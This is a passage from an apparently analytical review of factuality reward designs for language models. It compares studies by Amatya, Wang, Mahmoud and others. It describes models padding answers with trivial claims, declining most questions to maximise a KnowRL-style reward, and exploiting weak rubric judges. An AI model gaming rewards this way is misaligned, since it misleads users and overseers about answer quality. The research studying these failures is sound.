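Plain precision favors answers with few claims. If a model is 99% sure of one claim and less sure of all the others, its expected precision is highest when it states only that one. The smoothed term gives a one-claim answer at most 0.5. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, adding a claim with probability q of being supported raises expected precision when q is above S / T, but raises the expected smoothed term when q is above S / (T + 1). After one supported claim, these thresholds are 100% and 50%, so a model trained on plain precision gains nothing by adding a second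 claim, while one trained on the smoothed term gains by adding any claim that is more likely than not to be supported.

A trivial truth clears either threshold in any answer that contains an error, because it is almost certain to be supported.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | Precision | S / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak biography | 12 / 28 | 43% | 0.41 |
| Weak biography plus ten filler claims | 22 / 38 | 58% | 0.56 |
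| Accurate biography | 12 / 12 | 100% | 0.92 |
| Accurate biography plus ten filler claims | 22 / 22 | 100% | 0.96 |
| Direct answer about the bridge | 1 / 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Padded answer | 10 / 10 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Wrong padded answer | 9 / 10 | 90% | 0.82 |

The weak biography is close to what the untrained Llama model writes, since Amatya and colleagues count an average of 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6. Adding ten filler claims raises the first term of the biography's score by 0.15. Even if the filler makes the judge switch to preferring the original model's answer, the score loses only 0.1, so it still rises overall. Six filler claims are enough to offset that loss.

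For the accurate biography, the same ten claims add only 0.03, and losing a comparison would lower the score by more than that. At this weight, the relevance term can therefore discourage padding in answers that are already accurate, but not in poor ones. Padding raises the score most on subjects the model knows little about, which is where it appeared in the Leon Wildes case.

The combined reward does worse on the bridge question because a good answer to it is so short. If the judge prefers the direct answer, that answer totals 0.60, while the wrong padded answer gets 0.82 without winning its comparison. The direct answer would score higher only if μ were above 0.32. But a larger μ makes the reward depend more on an automated judge, and Xu and colleagues found that merely rephrasing a text usually raised such judges' scores. Designers of a combined reward therefore have to choose between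 a precise measure that ignores relevance and a judge that considers relevance but is easy to fool.

### Five methods on the same benchmark

Developers have proposed many ways to train models for factuality, each tested with its own models and data. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five of these methods and compared them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign train the model on stored answers that an evaluator has rated for factuality. KnowRL and FAITH reward correct short answers and, in some cases, declining to answer. FactGRPO is their name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

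The table shows results for 490 biographies. In the last two columns, only claims that a language model labeled relevant can earn credit.

| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision with relevance filter | F1@20 with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
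| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two results here are significantly better than the untrained model's. One is FAITH's filtered precision, which comes from biographies about three words long. The other is FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which is higher by 0.017. That gain is no longer significant when K is 23, the median claim count once the final FactGRPO model is added to the pool used to set K. The choice of K affects the score far more than the training does, since the untrained model's biographies score 0.44 when K is 5 and 0.33 when K is 29.

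There were no significant gains on general fact-seeking instructions or on two sets of short questions either. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Nearly all of this drop happened during the imitation stage, before training on the reward began, when accuracy fell to 23.6%.

Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions for every model that answered at length. These figures are upper limits, since only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant. Even so, a good part of what VeriScore credits may not answer the question.

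It is less clear that training caused the padding. FactGRPO was trained with a reward that rewards filler, but it didn't consistently produce more of it. Filler appeared in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share for any method that answered at length. Filtering lowered its precision by 4 points on biographies, compared with 7 for the untrained model, but by 15 points on general instructions, compared with 13.

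The incentive to add filler does show up in the data: FactGRPO's biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards on average. Amatya and colleagues left the relevance term out of a first run. In that run, the model answered a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez with an apology and a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. Adding the relevance term in a second run made no measurable difference.

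We can conclude little about the original method from that second result, because the reproduction ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and changed only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In the first run, the average reward went from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had hardly begun to optimize it. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once. Their comparison is strong evidence that relevance and K can change the verdict on a method, but weak evidence about what a model does after long training against one of these rewards.

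The source of evidence can also change whether a trained model scores above the untrained one. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

Some published gains were reproduced in the methods' original setups. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model. FLAME also improved factual precision again, but it didn't preserve helpfulness as its paper had claimed. Its answers won 38% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model's, versus 51% in the original paper.

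### When saying less is the safest strategy

KnowRL shows how a score can improve while a model becomes less useful. Its correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds.

Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 difficult factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. When they trained models with the method themselves, the settings in the KnowRL paper kept refusals near 0.2%. In four other runs, which used the settings in the released code or skipped the paper's initial training stage, the model ended up declining at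 least 97% of the time.

Long answers can shrink for a similar reason. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for thin content.

With an all-or-nothing reward, each extra claim adds another chance of losing the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, five claims all pass 77% of the time and ten 60%. A detailed answer therefore averages 0.77 with five claims and 0.60 with ten. A one-claim answer averages 0.75 even after the full penalty for too little detail, so the penalty is too small to justify giving ten claims.

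These results are for Qwen3-4B, one of the two models they trained, using the version of the method they adopted. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share supported.

| Benchmark | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
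| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The biographies improved by any measure of accuracy. They made half as many claims, yet the number of supported claims rose. On the other two benchmarks, supported claims made up about three-quarters of the drop in claims. The shorter answers are better if those lost claims were trivial or repeated, but Wang and colleagues didn't label them for importance.

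Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the answers detailed. One rewarded answers for having as many claims as the original model's, which made them longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. The other had a judge pick the more informative of two answers, ignoring accuracy, but this did not increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers anyway because the original model's contained so many errors.

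### Checklists as rewards

Counting claims encourages padding and checking them encourages brevity because neither reward specifies what the answer should contain. A checklist of required points does specify this, much like a list of vital nuggets. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a larger version of the same team, uses two language models to write required and optional points for each of 4,000 training prompts, and a third to merge the lists. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes, plus at most 0.2 for optional points once all the required ones are present.

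The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with five rewards. "Support" is the all-or-nothing check on factual statements, and "preference" is a judge's choice between the answer and one from the original model. The second row of rewards adapts the formula from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
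| Support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Support and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Checklist | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Training on the checklist alone more than doubled the number of claims but raised coverage by only about a fifth, so most of the additional claims didn't cover a new point on the checklist. Some may have explained a point more fully, but one would expect this pattern from a model that includes anything the checklist might contain. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, made 78% more claims and increased coverage by 45%.

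Longer answers could account for the entire drop in fully supported answers. If every claim in an answer has the same independent chance of being supported, a pass rate of 21.4% at 16 claims implies a 91% chance per claim, and a pass rate of 9.7% at 36 claims implies 94%. This calculation is rough because the figures average four different benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less during training than the all-or-nothing measure.

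Mixing the signals worked better. A reward that weights support at 0.5, the checklist at 0.4 and preference at 0.1 improved both support and coverage over the original model. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1. The mixed reward also raised the share of creative-writing comparisons that Qwen won from 21% to 29%, while the reward for support alone lowered it to 11%. A checklist can evidently keep models from retreating into short answers. However, the model with the best balance made 56% more claims than the original, and the study doesn't report how many of them readers needed.

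### Satisfying the list while the answer gets worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), examines how a model can exploit a checklist. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. During training, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checked which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models that were not used in training then graded the same answers.

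Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini grading, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B grading, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

In a third of the errors, the training judge accepted an answer that left out one part of a multi-part criterion. In a fifth, it accepted text on roughly the right topic in place of the specific point. For the bridge question, the judge would make this second error if it gave credit for "names the closed bridge" to an answer that discusses bridge closures in general.

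A better judge doesn't help if the list itself is incomplete. On medical questions, when the three strong models used the criteria, they preferred the answers trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They also rated five qualities on a 7-point scale, and these changed as follows during training:

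| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Answers became 2.8 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the criteria, since 90.2% of the total weight rewards an answer for containing something and only 8.6% penalizes errors or unwanted content. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could be bloated, tangential or subtly wrong. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This link is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by retraining the model with differently balanced criteria.

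The judges in the comparison without criteria had instructions to pay special attention to errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. These instructions are sensible, but they probably increased the original model's lead. By contrast, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved from about 0.23 to 0.32 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. However, HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, with 76% of its weight on content that should be present. No doctors or patients compared the two models' answers, so it is uncertain how much worse the longer ones were for a reader.

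Other researchers are developing ways to detect this kind of exploitation during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into a judge to identify when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading answers with both the training judge and a stronger one every 20 steps and tracking the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This can reveal that the training judge is easily fooled, but it won't detect padding that the criteria don't mention, because both judges use the same list.

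A direct charge for length avoids having to name every kind of padding. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a system called RioRAG on 10,000 questions. For each question, it retrieves web pages, and the evaluator extracts nuggets from them and merges these into a checklist. The reward is the share of nuggets in the answer, multiplied by

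exp[−k((L − L₀) / τ)^m]

when the answer's length L is above a limit L₀. The constants k, τ and m determine how fast the reward then falls.

On LongFact, RioRAG's answers contained 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 49.6% for a system that used retrieved pages without this training. A measure of information density rose from 53.5 to 138.8. On a second benchmark, the rate of made-up content fell from 37.0% to 20.9%. So a nugget reward doesn't have to make answers diffuse or inaccurate. Unlike the checklist-only model in *From Refuse to Richness*, RioRAG has a length penalty and can draw on documents when it answers. The main results don't separate the effects of these two differences. As with any word limit, padding isn't penalized if the answer stays below L₀.

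### Rewards from simulated readers and other answers

There is less evidence about training on the remaining kinds of score. In the clearest case of a reader test used as a reward, Band and colleagues trained a model with a simulated forecaster, but their main results aren't about padding.

*BOW* (2025) uses a related reward to teach models to reason about how a passage continues. The model writes out its reasoning, and a second model sees only that reasoning and predicts the next words. For its analysis, the paper simplifies the reward to log P(next words | reasoning) and shows that if the second model's probabilities are roughly accurate, maximizing this reward also maximizes the mutual information between the reasoning and the next words. It adds that the reasoning needn't be minimal. A sentence that leaves the second model's prediction unchanged therefore doesn't lower the reward.

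Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction scores to both evaluate and train models. In theory, this training makes honesty a local optimum, so a small move away from honest answers lowers the expected reward. That guarantee concerns deception, so an honest answer can still be full of trivial truths. If training kept the self-pairings in their printed algorithm, longer answers would directly earn higher rewards.

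The experiments on GEM, TVD-MI and the statement-level score were run on finished texts, so they don't show whether a model trained to raise one of these scores would learn to recite the standard background that other answers contain.
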